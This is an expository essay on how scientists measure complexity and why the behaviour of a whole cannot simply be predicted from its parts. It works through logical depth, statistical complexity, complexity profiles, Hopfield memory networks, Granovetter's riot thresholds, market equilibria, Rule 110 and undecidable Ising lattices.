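The observer has to choose which features count as regularities. On The Jim Rutt Show, Lloyd guesses that the air in a room has something like 10^30 bits of entropy but at most around a hundred thousand bits of effective complexity. The smaller figure covers such things as the mixture of gases, the temperature, the pressure and the ways in which the molecules can react. That is a sensible list, but someone chose it. When the interviewer asks how to do the same for a bacterium, Lloyd replies that one must first say which kind of bacterium one means, and from where. (He offers one from his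 own gut.)

In a survey of such measures, Wiesner and Ladyman made the same complaint, using a rain forest as their example. The instruction to find the set to which the forest belongs is too vague for anyone to follow. Standish concludes more generally that observers can agree on the complexity of things if they classify them in the same way. Without such agreement, he thinks, the number is meaningless.

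Bennett's own measure, *logical depth*, concerns how hard a thing is to create. It replaces the length of the program with the time the program takes to run. A billion 1s have a short program and a billion coin tosses have a long one, but neither is deep, because both programs only print. The first billion digits of pi are deep, because every short program that produces them has to do a lot of calculation. Standish gives a more useful example, a printed almanac of tides. The laws of motion and gravity contain the same information in far less space, but a sailor who had only the laws would have to work out every tide.

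In the exact definition, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Bennett treats programs as explanations and the extra bits as ad hoc assumptions, so every quick explanation of a deep object relies on a large coincidence.

Bennett proves that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result he calls the "slow growth law." This law makes it extremely unlikely that a flask of sterile broth will turn into a culture of bacteria without a bacterium to start from, even though the second law of thermodynamics would allow it, because the culture contains evidence of a long history and the broth doesn't. Adding one bacterium supplies nearly all of the depth, and the millions of copies that follow add little.

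This fits the intuition that complex things take a long time to make, but there is no general way to calculate it. Finding the shortest program means ruling out all the shorter ones, and nobody has a method for telling whether an arbitrary program that is still running will ever stop. Bennett accepts that people can prove an object is deep, with enormous effort, but can never prove that one is shallow. The observer also has to turn the object into a string of digits and choose the significance level.

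Lloyd and Pagels tried a physical version, *thermodynamic depth*, which depends on the probabilities of the different histories that could have led to a system's present state. They meant it to capture history, but Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) explain in *Measuring complexity* that its growth, as one looks further back in time, is an entropy rate. It therefore captures disorder, which was the original problem.

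### Statistical complexity

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young define complexity in terms of prediction. Suppose someone records a system's behavior as a string of symbols. Crutchfield and Young group together all pasts that give the same odds for everything that comes next, and call each group a *causal state*. The *statistical complexity* is the Shannon entropy of these states, which is the average amount of information about the past that a perfect predictor must remember.

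Suppose a fair coin generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. Past flips don't help predict the next one, so there is only one causal state and the statistical complexity is zero. If the sequence strictly alternates instead, the predictor must remember whether the last digit was a 0 or a 1. These two states are equally common, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit.

Another source follows every 0 with a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, but always follows a 1 with a 0. The last digit still determines the source's state. The source produces 0s two-thirds of the time, so the entropy formula gives 0.92 bits. This mixture of order and chance therefore scores lower than perfect order.

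Wiesner and Ladyman use this kind of result to correct an early account of the method, which placed complex processes between simple repetition and pure randomness. For a given number of causal states, a perfectly repetitive sequence always scores highest, and longer repeating patterns score higher than shorter ones. A pattern that repeats every 1,024 digits scores 10 bits. They conclude that statistical complexity measures order and memory.

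That makes it less general as a measure of complexity, but it is still the most useful of these quantities for a forecaster. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal states are the smallest model that predicts as well as anything can from the past, and that no other model of the same size does equally well. Researchers have also calculated this measure for atmospheric turbulence and the shapes of proteins, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the method to simple models of magnets. Wiesner and Ladyman are therefore too harsh when they write that none of the classic measures can be put into practice, and their own paper lists several of these calculations.

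Here the observer chooses what to record, how finely and how often. A pendulum recorded only as "left" or "right" will have different causal states from the same pendulum recorded to the nearest millimetre. The method also assumes that the odds stay the same over time, but they may change if the components adapt.

### Complexity at every scale

To deal with the problem of the gas, Bar-Yam replaced the single number with a *complexity profile*, which gives the number of bits needed to describe a system at each scale when all finer detail is ignored. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) applies this to a human and a gas made of the same atoms. The gas is more complex at the smallest scale, but the human is more complex at larger ones.

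Allen and colleagues use "scale" to mean the number of components that act together, though the word can also refer to length or time. If one investor sells a few shares for private reasons, that is behaviour at scale 1. A panic in which thousands sell at once is behaviour at a scale of thousands. It also takes few bits to describe, because anyone who knows what one seller is doing can infer what the others are doing.

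The simple cases below each have eight components, and each component has two equally likely states, like a coin. The components fall into blocks. Components in the same block are always in the same state, and the blocks are independent. Each block therefore takes 1 bit to describe, and it contributes that bit at every scale up to the number of components in the block.

If all eight are independent, they form eight blocks of one, which gives 8 bits at scale 1 and none at larger scales. Four pairs whose members always match give 4 bits at scales 1 and 2. If all eight always match, one bit describes them all at every scale from 1 to 8. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam work through a case with unequal blocks, two of three and one of two.

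| Eight two-state components | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Each scale from 4 to 8 | Sum over scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 8 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Four identical pairs | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Blocks of three, three and two | 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 8 |
| All identical | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 8 |

Every row sums to 8. Allen and colleagues prove that, in general, the sum over all scales equals the sum of the components' individual entropies. In the case of blocks, a bit shared by three components counts at three scales, and it also counts three times when the components' entropies are added one by one. Coordination therefore moves information to larger scales and reduces variety at smaller ones. For example, eight matching coins can act together, but only in two ways.

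The table also shows how little can be learned from the components separately. In every row, each coin on its own comes up heads half the time. Someone who recorded each coin separately and never compared the records could work out the sum, but not how it is spread over the scales.

Comparing the coins two at a time would help here, but it isn't always enough. Allen and colleagues describe three digits that are equally likely to be 000, 011, 101 or 110. Any two digits determine the third, because the total is always even, but checking every pair would reveal no connection, because any two are statistically independent. The profile for this system is 2 bits at scale 1, 2 bits at scale 2 and minus 1 bit at scale 3. The sum is 3, as it should be, but it is hard to say what a negative amount of information means.

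Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam avoid negative values with a different definition, in which the observer successively cuts the system into more parts and counts the information that the parts share. The resulting profile depends on where the observer cuts. For example, suppose four coins form two matching pairs. If the first cut separates the partners in each pair, the profile is 2 bits at scales 1 and 2, as expected. If it keeps the partners together, the profile is 2 bits at scale 1, none at scale 2, and 1 bit each at scales 3 and 4, although no more than two coins act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that no cut is correct in an absolute sense, though some suit the system much better than others.

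The exact profile of Allen and colleagues is also hard to compute, because it requires the joint entropy of every possible subset of the components. Eight components have 255 such subsets, and a hundred have about 10^30. *Computationally Tractable Pairwise Complexity Profile* (2012) offers an approximation that is faster to compute. It is built from the connections between pairs, so it can miss dependencies like the one among the three digits above.

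### What a forecaster can learn

Few people still expect these efforts to converge on one number. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) says that a single measure for all cases no longer seems a valid scientific goal. Gell-Mann and Lloyd also accept that capturing everything people mean by complexity would take many different quantities, though they think effective complexity comes closest to the ordinary meaning.

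Wiesner and Ladyman go further, arguing that complexity is a collection of features, so no number measures it *as such*. Entropy measures disorder, effective complexity measures order, and logical depth combines order with history. They know of no direct measure of feedback, only of its effects. (Here they also require every complex system to have disorder, contrary to Kinney's reading of their book.) Their view explains why the measures disagree so often. In practice, it means deciding which feature matters before choosing a number.

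In *Complexity Measures* (1999), an online notebook he has kept up to date, the statistician Cosma Shalizi complains that most of these quantities are impossible to compute for anything one cares about, and that almost none of them is connected to any other variable. Temperature, by contrast, is useful to measure because it appears in laws about other things. Shalizi makes an exception for statistical complexity. He helped develop its theory, so he is not a neutral judge, but the exception seems fair.

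The entropy rate limits how well anyone can predict a system from its past output. If a source of 0s and 1s has an entropy rate of 1 bit per digit, no prediction based on that output can do better than guessing. The statistical complexity is the amount of memory that the best possible forecast requires. A complexity profile can show whether the system becomes easy to describe at some scale. For a gas, the profile falls steeply from an enormous value at scale 1 to a low plateau, because only common influences such as the temperature remain over a wide range of larger scales.

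Profiles can also show that a system is bound to fail at some task. Under a principle from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, a system needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove a version that applies at every scale. For example, the ants in an army may individually act in more than enough different ways, but still be unable to move a large object unless many of them pull together. A system that meets the requirement at every scale may still fail by responding in the wrong way.

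All of these uses need data on the whole system's behavior, or a model that supplies it. The results apply only to the conditions that produced the data. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that the same system may behave differently in another environment, and they call their method "purely descriptive" because it leaves out cause and effect.

In one of their examples, two thermostats in different rooms always switch on together. A wire may connect them, or the rooms may just get cold at the same time. The complexity profile is the same in both cases, but if someone moves one thermostat to another country, the forecast depends on whether there was a wire.

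## Why is it not enough to study the parts one by one?

Someone could find out whether a wire joins the two thermostats by warming one room and watching the thermostat in the other. Removing both and testing them on a workbench wouldn't help, because each would switch on in the cold and off in the warm whether or not a wire had ever connected them. Bar-Yam made a general claim of this kind in 1997, but he stated it in two ways that seem to contradict each other.

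### Bar-Yam's two statements

Bar-Yam defines a complex system as one whose behaviour "cannot be simply inferred" from that of its components. But in *Overview*, the opening chapter of his textbook, he also says that many people take emergence to mean that the behaviour of the parts doesn't capture the behaviour of the whole, and he calls this "a serious misunderstanding". He argues that the parts' behaviour does contain the collective behaviour, if someone studies the parts in the context where they normally operate.

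The two statements are compatible. The first is only that nobody can *simply* infer the whole from the parts, so the inference may be possible but hard. The second is about parts in context, which may behave quite differently from the same parts alone.

Both qualifications matter in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell of a grid is either alive or dead, and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A living cell on its own always dies and a dead cell on its own stays dead, so anyone who tested the cells one at a time would predict an empty grid.

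The grid can fill with activity. Five living cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which travels one cell diagonally every four steps. To predict this, an experimenter has to test a cell with neighbours. The cell can be in either of two states and have from zero to eight living neighbours, so 18 tests reveal the whole rule. The rule and the starting pattern then determine the grid's behaviour, although working it out may take a great many steps.

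Bar-Yam's second statement is useful only if an experimenter can recreate the relevant context of a part without already having the whole system, as with the 18 tests. If the context is everything else in the system doing what it normally does, the statement is trivially true, because studying every part in context then means watching the whole system, without predicting anything.

There can also be too many contexts to test. Eighteen tests are enough for a cell because it responds only to how *many* neighbours are alive. If it mattered which ones were alive, there would be 2 × 2^8 = 512 cases. A part that responds to the exact on-or-off states of 30 others could face 2^30 situations, or about a billion. NECSI, the New England Complex Systems Institute, concludes in an online list of key ideas that nobody can fully describe a part's responses by testing them, except in very simple environments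 or with simplifying assumptions. It applies this to behaviourism in psychology and to computer chips with many inputs. The arithmetic is right, but most scientific work uses simplifying assumptions and so falls under the exception.

Bar-Yam recommends the *mean-field approximation* as a way to study parts in context. It assumes that everything around a part can be replaced with an average. If a part has 30 neighbours that are each on or off, this reduces about a billion possible situations to 31, one for each possible number of neighbours that are on. The approximation fails if it matters which neighbours are on.

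Bar-Yam's advice to experimenters is "Don't take it apart". Removing a part to see what changes can also mislead. In an example from the NECSI list, a radio squeals when someone pulls out a vacuum tube, but that doesn't mean the tube's purpose was to suppress squeals. The list recommends changing one part and watching how the others respond, which is what warming one of the rooms does.

### Strong emergence, weak emergence and context

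People who say that a whole is more than its parts may mean something much stronger than Bar-Yam did in 1997. On one view, the whole has powers that its parts do not give it. Philosophers call this *strong emergence*.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) discusses the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's careful account of strong emergence. In this account, an emergent property cannot change unless something about the parts changes. But no part has the property, it is not just a matter of how the parts are arranged, and it directly influences what the parts do. For example, a mind would be strongly emergent if it moved the molecules in a brain by a power that didn't come from the molecules and their arrangement.

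The main objection is to this "downward causation". Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner note in their 2011 draft that many people hold that every physical effect has a physical cause. If so, the other molecules and forces already account for each molecule's motion. An extra push from the whole would either change nothing or break the laws that describe the molecules. Bedau calls such a power "uncomfortably like magic", because by definition it can't come from combining the powers of the parts.

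He grants that strong emergence is logically possible, but he also objects that science has no use for it. Its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were about 25 years old by then. This is good evidence that scientists were getting on without strong emergence, as they can when explaining a traffic jam, but only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

In Bedau's alternative, *weak emergence*, the parts still determine the whole. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's external conditions and the rules that govern its parts, "but only by simulation". External conditions include the starting state and any later influence from outside or from chance. A simulation applies the rules one step at a time, so predicting twice as far ahead takes roughly twice as much work.

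His example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five living cells in the Game of Life. It throws out gliders and debris irregularly, and nobody can tell from the five cells whether it will grow forever. The only known way to find out was to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Bedau insists that this is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on what anybody knows. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, critics such as Wilson (2013) objected that a definition based on what can't be derived is really about knowledge. The critics have a point in practice, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists. (Whether anyone can prove that there is no shortcut is a separate mathematical question.)

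Bar-Yam's claim about context is compatible with weak emergence. His claim is about what to measure, while weak emergence is about how much work it takes to get from those measurements to a prediction. In the Game of Life, measuring how a cell behaves takes 18 tests, and running the R pentomino until it stabilizes then takes 1,103 steps.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, Bar-Yam (2004) later defended something he also called strong emergence. His example works like the three digits whose total is always even. If a string of ten bits must have an odd number of 1s, only someone who sees all ten can notice the rule. He attributes the rule to something in the environment that selects which strings are allowed. The whole therefore doesn't act on its parts in O'Connor's sense, so the objection to downward causation doesn't apply.

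The example does show that his 1997 claim needs more careful wording. An observer could watch every bit in its normal place for years, keep ten separate records, and never discover the rule. To discover it, the observer would need each record to include what the other nine bits were doing at the same moment.

### A gas and a memory

Sometimes we can learn about a system's properties from a sample of it, even if a single component isn't enough. Bar-Yam calls the pressure of a gas only locally emergent for this reason. Similarly, we can learn little about water from one molecule, but a microscopic drop is enough. A *globally* emergent property belongs only to the system as a whole.

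How strongly the parts interact doesn't determine which kind a property is. The atoms in a block of copper hold each other firmly in place, yet a chip of it has the same density as the block. Bar-Yam therefore prefers to call the parts of a complex system *interdependent*, which is a stronger requirement than interacting.

His example of global emergence is the physicist John Hopfield's model of memory. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether many simple neurons could store and recall memories without a designer planning the circuit. In the version that Bar-Yam uses, each of N neurons is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a synapse connects every pair. A memory is a pattern of ons and offs across all the neurons.

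To store p patterns, one sets the strength of the synapse between neurons i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) × (sum over the stored patterns of ξ_i ξ_j)

where ξ_i is the state of neuron i in a pattern. Two neurons that are in the same state in most patterns get a positive synapse, and two that usually differ get a negative one. To recall a pattern, one starts the network in some state and updates the neurons. Each neuron adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the strengths of the synapses, and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative.

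Suppose six neurons store the single pattern + + + − − −, and the network starts with the first neuron wrong, as − + + − − −. The second and third neurons are on and have positive synapses to the first, so each contributes +1/6. The other three are off and have negative synapses to it, so each of them also contributes +1/6. The total is +5/6, so the first neuron switches on. While the first neuron is still wrong, the second gets −1/6 from it and +4/6 from the rest, so it stays on. The network has recovered the whole pattern from most of it, much as a person can complete a famous line of *Hamlet* after hearing the first few words.

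With many patterns, the others get in the way. *Neural Networks I*, a later chapter of Bar-Yam's textbook, compares a signal with noise. When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern contributes about 1 to the total that keeps each neuron in its correct state. The other patterns contribute about N × p terms, each of which is +1/N or −1/N at random. Random terms partly cancel, so their sum typically has a size of

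√(N p) / N = √(p/N)

Recall works while this noise is small compared with 1, but collapses when p/N exceeds 0.144. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, the network nearly always recalled 5 patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different.

In a network of 1,000 neurons that stores 50 patterns, the noise is √0.05, or about 0.22, of the signal. Only a few neurons in a million are unstable, and recall is excellent. If we isolate 100 of the neurons and keep the synapses among them, those synapses still carry traces of all 50 patterns, but each neuron has lost nine-tenths of its connections. The ratio p/N is now 0.5, and the noise rises to 0.71 of the signal. About 8 per cent of the neurons in a stored pattern switch to the wrong state at the first update, which causes errors in other neurons, and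 the group can't hold even its own section of a memory.

Bar-Yam says that a small piece fails in this way if the network stores more than a few patterns. By his own formula, though, a piece of 100 neurons can store about 14. If the network had stored only ten, the piece would have kept its share of them. Whether the memory counts as local or global therefore depends on how many patterns the network stores and how large a piece someone cuts out.

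The loss barely affects the other 900 neurons, since 50/900 is still far below the limit. Hopfield also found that performance declines gradually as synapses fail. This is awkward for Bar-Yam, who thinks the best model of a truly complex system is one in which removing a part changes how the *rest* behaves, because in his leading example removal mostly changes how the removed part behaves.

The order of updates can also change the result, even when the neurons and synapses are the same. Suppose the six neurons start with three right and three wrong. If all of them update at once, every neuron switches, and they keep switching back and forth forever. If they update one at a time, the result depends on which neuron goes first. If it is one of the wrong neurons, it switches to the right state and the network recovers the pattern. If it is one of the right neurons, it switches to the wrong state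 and the network settles into the mirror image, − − − + + +.

### A crowd of 100

A neuron in this network responds to a weighted total, which needs a synapse for every pair of neurons. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied a simpler response. He gave each person in a crowd a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. A threshold is a simple response function, and researchers have since measured response functions in AI agents.

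Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker.

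Testing each person alone in the square would give the same result for both crowds, since only the person with threshold 0 riots without company. The tests would therefore predict one rioter, which is right for the second crowd, but 100 people riot in the first. The thresholds are enough to predict both outcomes, but they describe how people respond to others, so measuring them requires testing people among others.

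The calculation is short. If r(t) is the proportion rioting at step t, and F(x) is the proportion of people with a threshold of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when the two sides are equal. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for everyone to join. For every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. In the altered crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the condition fails at L = 1.

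Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but Granovetter found a similar jump with thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just above. The average threshold is the same in both cases, so knowing it precisely would not help anyone foresee the jump.

Granovetter also dropped the assumption that everyone sees and copies everyone else equally. Suppose friends count double, and 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting. A bystander with a threshold of 50 per cent has 20 friends there, 15 of whom are rioting. The bystander's count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so the bystander joins. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth added such friendships to simulations of the original crowd, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter. The altered crowd was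 much more stable and rarely produced more than five to ten rioters.

Even crowds drawn at random from the same city can end differently. If 1 per cent of a large city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, a random crowd of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody with threshold 0, and a further 14 per cent chance of containing one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So over half of these crowds end with one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

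Real people probably don't have such exact thresholds, and this weakens the example. Macy and Evtushenko replaced each threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the riot grows, and let people drop out again. In one version, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(0.2 (T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage already rioting. With one rioter in the altered crowd, each person with threshold 2 has a 45 per cent chance of joining at the next step, and someone with threshold 5 has a 31 per cent chance. The missing person no longer stops the riot. Macy and Evtushenko found that much of the unpredictability disappeared, so making individuals less predictable made the group *more* predictable.

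This result comes from a model, and Granovetter's paper didn't test his model on real crowds either. The result suggests that a tiny difference between groups matters most when their members follow sharp rules exactly. But the distribution of thresholds and the pattern of friendships can still matter when the rules are loose.

### Rational traders

Economists spent much of the twentieth century trying to explain markets in terms of individuals. They found that they could infer surprisingly little about the total demand for goods from the assumption that each person is rational, meaning that the person chooses the best option they can afford according to consistent preferences.

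Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, sets out the problem for an economy in which people only exchange what they already own. Person a owns a bundle of goods e_a, which is worth p · e_a at prices p, and wants to consume the bundle f_a. The *excess demand* is what everyone wants minus what everyone has:

F(p) = Σ [f_a(p, p · e_a) − e_a]

Prices are in equilibrium when F(p) = 0, so that no good is in short supply or left over. If everyone spends exactly what their possessions are worth, then p · F(p) = 0 at any prices. This is *Walras' law*, and it means that any shortages are matched by surpluses of equal total value.

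A small example shows what can go wrong. Ann owns ten apples and always wants two apples with each loaf of bread. Bob owns ten loaves and always wants two loaves with each apple. A loaf costs 1. If each has a fixed budget of 10 and the price of an apple doubles from 1 to 2, Ann cuts her purchases from 6.67 apples to 4, and Bob cuts his from 3.33 to 2.5. Tested separately, each buys fewer apples when the price rises.

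In the market, Ann's budget rises with the price of apples because she owns all ten. At a price of 1, she and Bob together want exactly ten apples. At a price of 2, Ann's apples are worth 20, so she wants to keep 8 of them. Bob still wants 2.5. Together they want 10.5 apples, so doubling the price has created a shortage. If sellers respond to shortages by raising prices, the price moves further from the equilibrium.

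Ann and Bob are a mild case. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that, over a range of relative prices, the excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial. A polynomial can cross zero many times, and each crossing is a price at which the market for that good clears. Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu then developed this into the *Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem*. Under this theorem, if a continuous function of prices obeys Walras' law and stays the same when all prices rise in proportion, some economy of rational people has exactly that excess demand, as long as no price is too close to zero. The economy needs no more people than there are goods. Mantel later showed that this holds even if everyone, like Ann and Bob, would spend a larger budget in the same proportions as a smaller one.

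Rationality therefore does not guarantee that demand falls as prices rise, or that only one set of prices clears the market. In his lecture, Debreu describes the requirement of a single equilibrium as excessively strong, and economists settled for weaker results. Under suitable conditions, at least one equilibrium exists, and for almost every distribution of possessions there are finitely many equilibria, which shift smoothly if the possessions change slightly. Without that smoothness, Debreu explains, the slightest error in the data could lead to entirely different predictions.

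The theorem shows how little follows about a market from the general fact that its members are rational. It doesn't show that nobody can predict a market from its members, though it is sometimes read that way. Someone who knew what each person owned, and each person's demand at every price and budget, could still add everything up with Debreu's formula. Economists who wanted stronger conclusions had to make assumptions about how tastes and incomes vary across the population, just as Granovetter needed the whole distribution of thresholds.

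### What an isolated test leaves out

The isolated tests in these examples are all accurate. They fail as forecasts because each leaves out something that the group's behaviour depends on.

| System | Result of isolated tests | Behaviour of the group | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | Every living cell dies | Some patterns travel or grow | How a cell responds to its neighbours |
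| Memory network | A neuron without input switches on or off at random | The network completes stored patterns | Which neurons affect which, how strongly and in what order they update |
| Crowd | One person in 100 riots | One person or all 100 riot | Everyone's thresholds, and who pays attention to whom |
| Apple market | Each person buys fewer apples when the price rises | Together they want more than exist | Who owns what, and so how prices change budgets |

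Filling these gaps takes far more measurements in some systems than in others. In the Game of Life, 18 tests of one cell are enough for a grid of any size, because all the cells follow the same rule. For the crowd, we have to measure 100 thresholds and, if friendships matter, check up to 4,950 pairs of people. The network of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 synapses to measure. Their average strength wouldn't help, because with random patterns the positive and negative strengths nearly cancel, and the memories are stored in the differences between the strengths.

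## How far can the whole be predicted when every part is known?

Measuring half a million synapses would be tedious but possible. For some systems, though, there is provably no general way to forecast what they will do, even if we know every rule, every connection and the starting state. Physicists can still predict magnets and gases, so it matters what the proofs cover.

### Rules that can run any program

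The simplest examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells that are black (1) or white (0). All the cells update at once, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours. A rule gives a result for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number. This is Rule 110:

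| Left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Eight tests therefore show exactly how a cell behaves, and for some rules the forecast is then easy. Under Rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier, so a black stretch loses one cell at each end per step. We can therefore calculate, without running the steps, that a stretch of 1,001 black cells disappears after 501 steps.

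Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut. Finding the outcome then takes as much work as going through the steps. Bedau's weak emergence relies on the same idea. Wolfram argues that a shortcut needs calculations more sophisticated than those the system itself performs. But some systems are *universal computers*, meaning that they can run any program given the right starting state. No forecaster has anything more powerful than a universal computer, so no forecaster can have a shortcut for every computation such a system performs.

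The effort needed to predict a cellular automaton can differ greatly between rules. Suppose we want the colour of a cell after a million steps, a number that takes only seven digits to write. For a rule like 128, finding the answer takes about as long as reading the question, but for a universal automaton it may take about a million steps of work.

Questions about what a system will do over unlimited time can be *undecidable*, which means that no single procedure answers them correctly in every case. For example, running a pattern for a million steps may show that it dies out, but a pattern that survives that long might still die later. For a universal automaton, no general method can determine how long to wait.

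Wolfram's larger claim, that most physical systems are like this, is a conjecture. He lists some physical systems in which someone could build a universal computer, including electric circuits and gases of hard spheres with obstructions, but concedes that the constructions are "arcane". He also notes that scientists study many systems only by simulation, but this could be because they haven't yet found the shortcuts. The undecidability also requires a system with infinitely many possible states. A ring of 100 cells has only about 10^30, so it must eventually repeat one, and its whole future is computable in principle, though computing it may take far too long in practice.

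Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, and Cook (2004) proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. According to Wolfram Science, the proof shows that Rule 110 can imitate any *cyclic tag system*, which has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words. At each step, the system deletes the first digit of the string, adds the current word to the end if that digit was a 1, and moves on to the next word in the list. Cyclic tag systems can run any program, though very slowly. In Rule 110, the digits are carried by moving patterns that collide, like the gliders in the Game of Life.

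The construction needs an infinite row with a repeating pattern on each side. Nobody knows whether a finite starting pattern would be enough, according to *Rule 110*, a page on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages. Not every starting row is hard to forecast. An all-white row stays white forever, and Cook's proof doesn't show how common the hard rows are.

### A magnet that runs a computer

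Similar results hold for the *Ising model*, which represents a magnet as a grid of *spins*. Each spin points up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. In the simplest version, a neighbouring pair has energy −J if the two spins are the same and +J if they differ. The *magnetization*, m, is the average of all the spins. At absolute zero the magnet is in its *ground state*, the arrangement with the lowest energy, and at higher temperatures heat flips spins at random.

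In the simplest version the ground state is obvious, with all the spins up or all of them down. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, let the strengths of the interactions vary within a block of spins and repeated that block endlessly, so one block specifies every interaction in the infinite lattice. They proved that no general procedure can work out the ground-state magnetization of such lattices from their interactions.

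The interactions are chosen so that a block reaches its lowest energy only if the spins on its bottom edge are a particular logical function of the spins on its top edge. For example, the bottom spin might be 1 unless both top spins are 1. Copies of that function can be combined into any computer circuit, so a row of blocks can compute one step of a cellular automaton, and the next row down computes the next step. A magnetic field along the top edge sets the starting state.

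They then inserted large "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all up or all down depending on the state of a cell in the automaton. The magnetization therefore depends on the proportion of cells that are alive, averaged over all time. In a universal automaton that proportion can depend on the result of a computation, so a general method for finding the magnetization could be used to answer undecidable questions.

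Gu and colleagues present their theorem as support for Anderson's *More Is Different*. They conclude that even a complete theory of microscopic interactions might not be enough to derive every macroscopic law. The theorem itself is narrower, covering only specially designed magnets at absolute zero. They expect it to extend to higher temperatures but have not proved this. The theorem also implies that nobody can prove the value of the magnetization for at least one particular lattice, but there is no sign that this is true of any ordinary magnet.

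The lattice also has to be infinite. They acknowledge that most scientists consider finite systems computable, but argue that physicists need infinite systems to understand real ones, because concepts such as phase transitions apply only in the infinite limit.

That is true of phase transitions. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains that the formulas for a finite magnet add up a finite number of smooth terms, so they can't produce a sudden jump. A large magnet only changes very steeply. The infinite system is still a good guide to the large one because, as *Less is Different* (2011) points out, the range of conditions over which the two differ can shrink towards nothing as the number of sites grows.

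In the lattices of Gu and colleagues, by contrast, if the program stops after a trillion rows, the first billion may look nothing like the infinite average. The undecidable quantity for these lattices may therefore not be useful to someone with a finite magnet, whose problem is how long the calculation takes.

Gu and colleagues also suggest that undecidability might explain why nobody has solved the three-dimensional Ising model exactly. *Data Field Theory* (July 2026) still reports no exact solution above two dimensions. But physicists can predict a lot without one. For example, *Correlated molecular-field theory for Ising models* (Wysin and Kaplan, 2000) lists the transition temperature for a cubic lattice to five digits, from an approximation that improves with more terms.

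### Leaving out the detail

Wolfram's argument is about exact forecasts, which people seldom need. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) asked whether irreducible automata might become predictable under *coarse-graining*, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables.

They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell, according to a fixed scheme. They then looked for a new automaton to run on the simplified row. For every starting row, running the original for N steps and then simplifying had to give exactly the same row as simplifying first and running the new automaton for one step.

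Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. A cell becomes black only if the three cells above it were 111, 100 or 001. Suppose N is 3 and a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black. Three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row. This is because neighbouring cells have overlapping triples, so the only triple that could follow 100 and make a black cell is 001, and no triple that makes a black cell can follow 001. Unbroken black stretches therefore lose one cell at each end per step. After three steps, a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black before, which is Rule 128 applied to blocks.

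Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules in some way. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that more computing power would let them coarse-grain these too.

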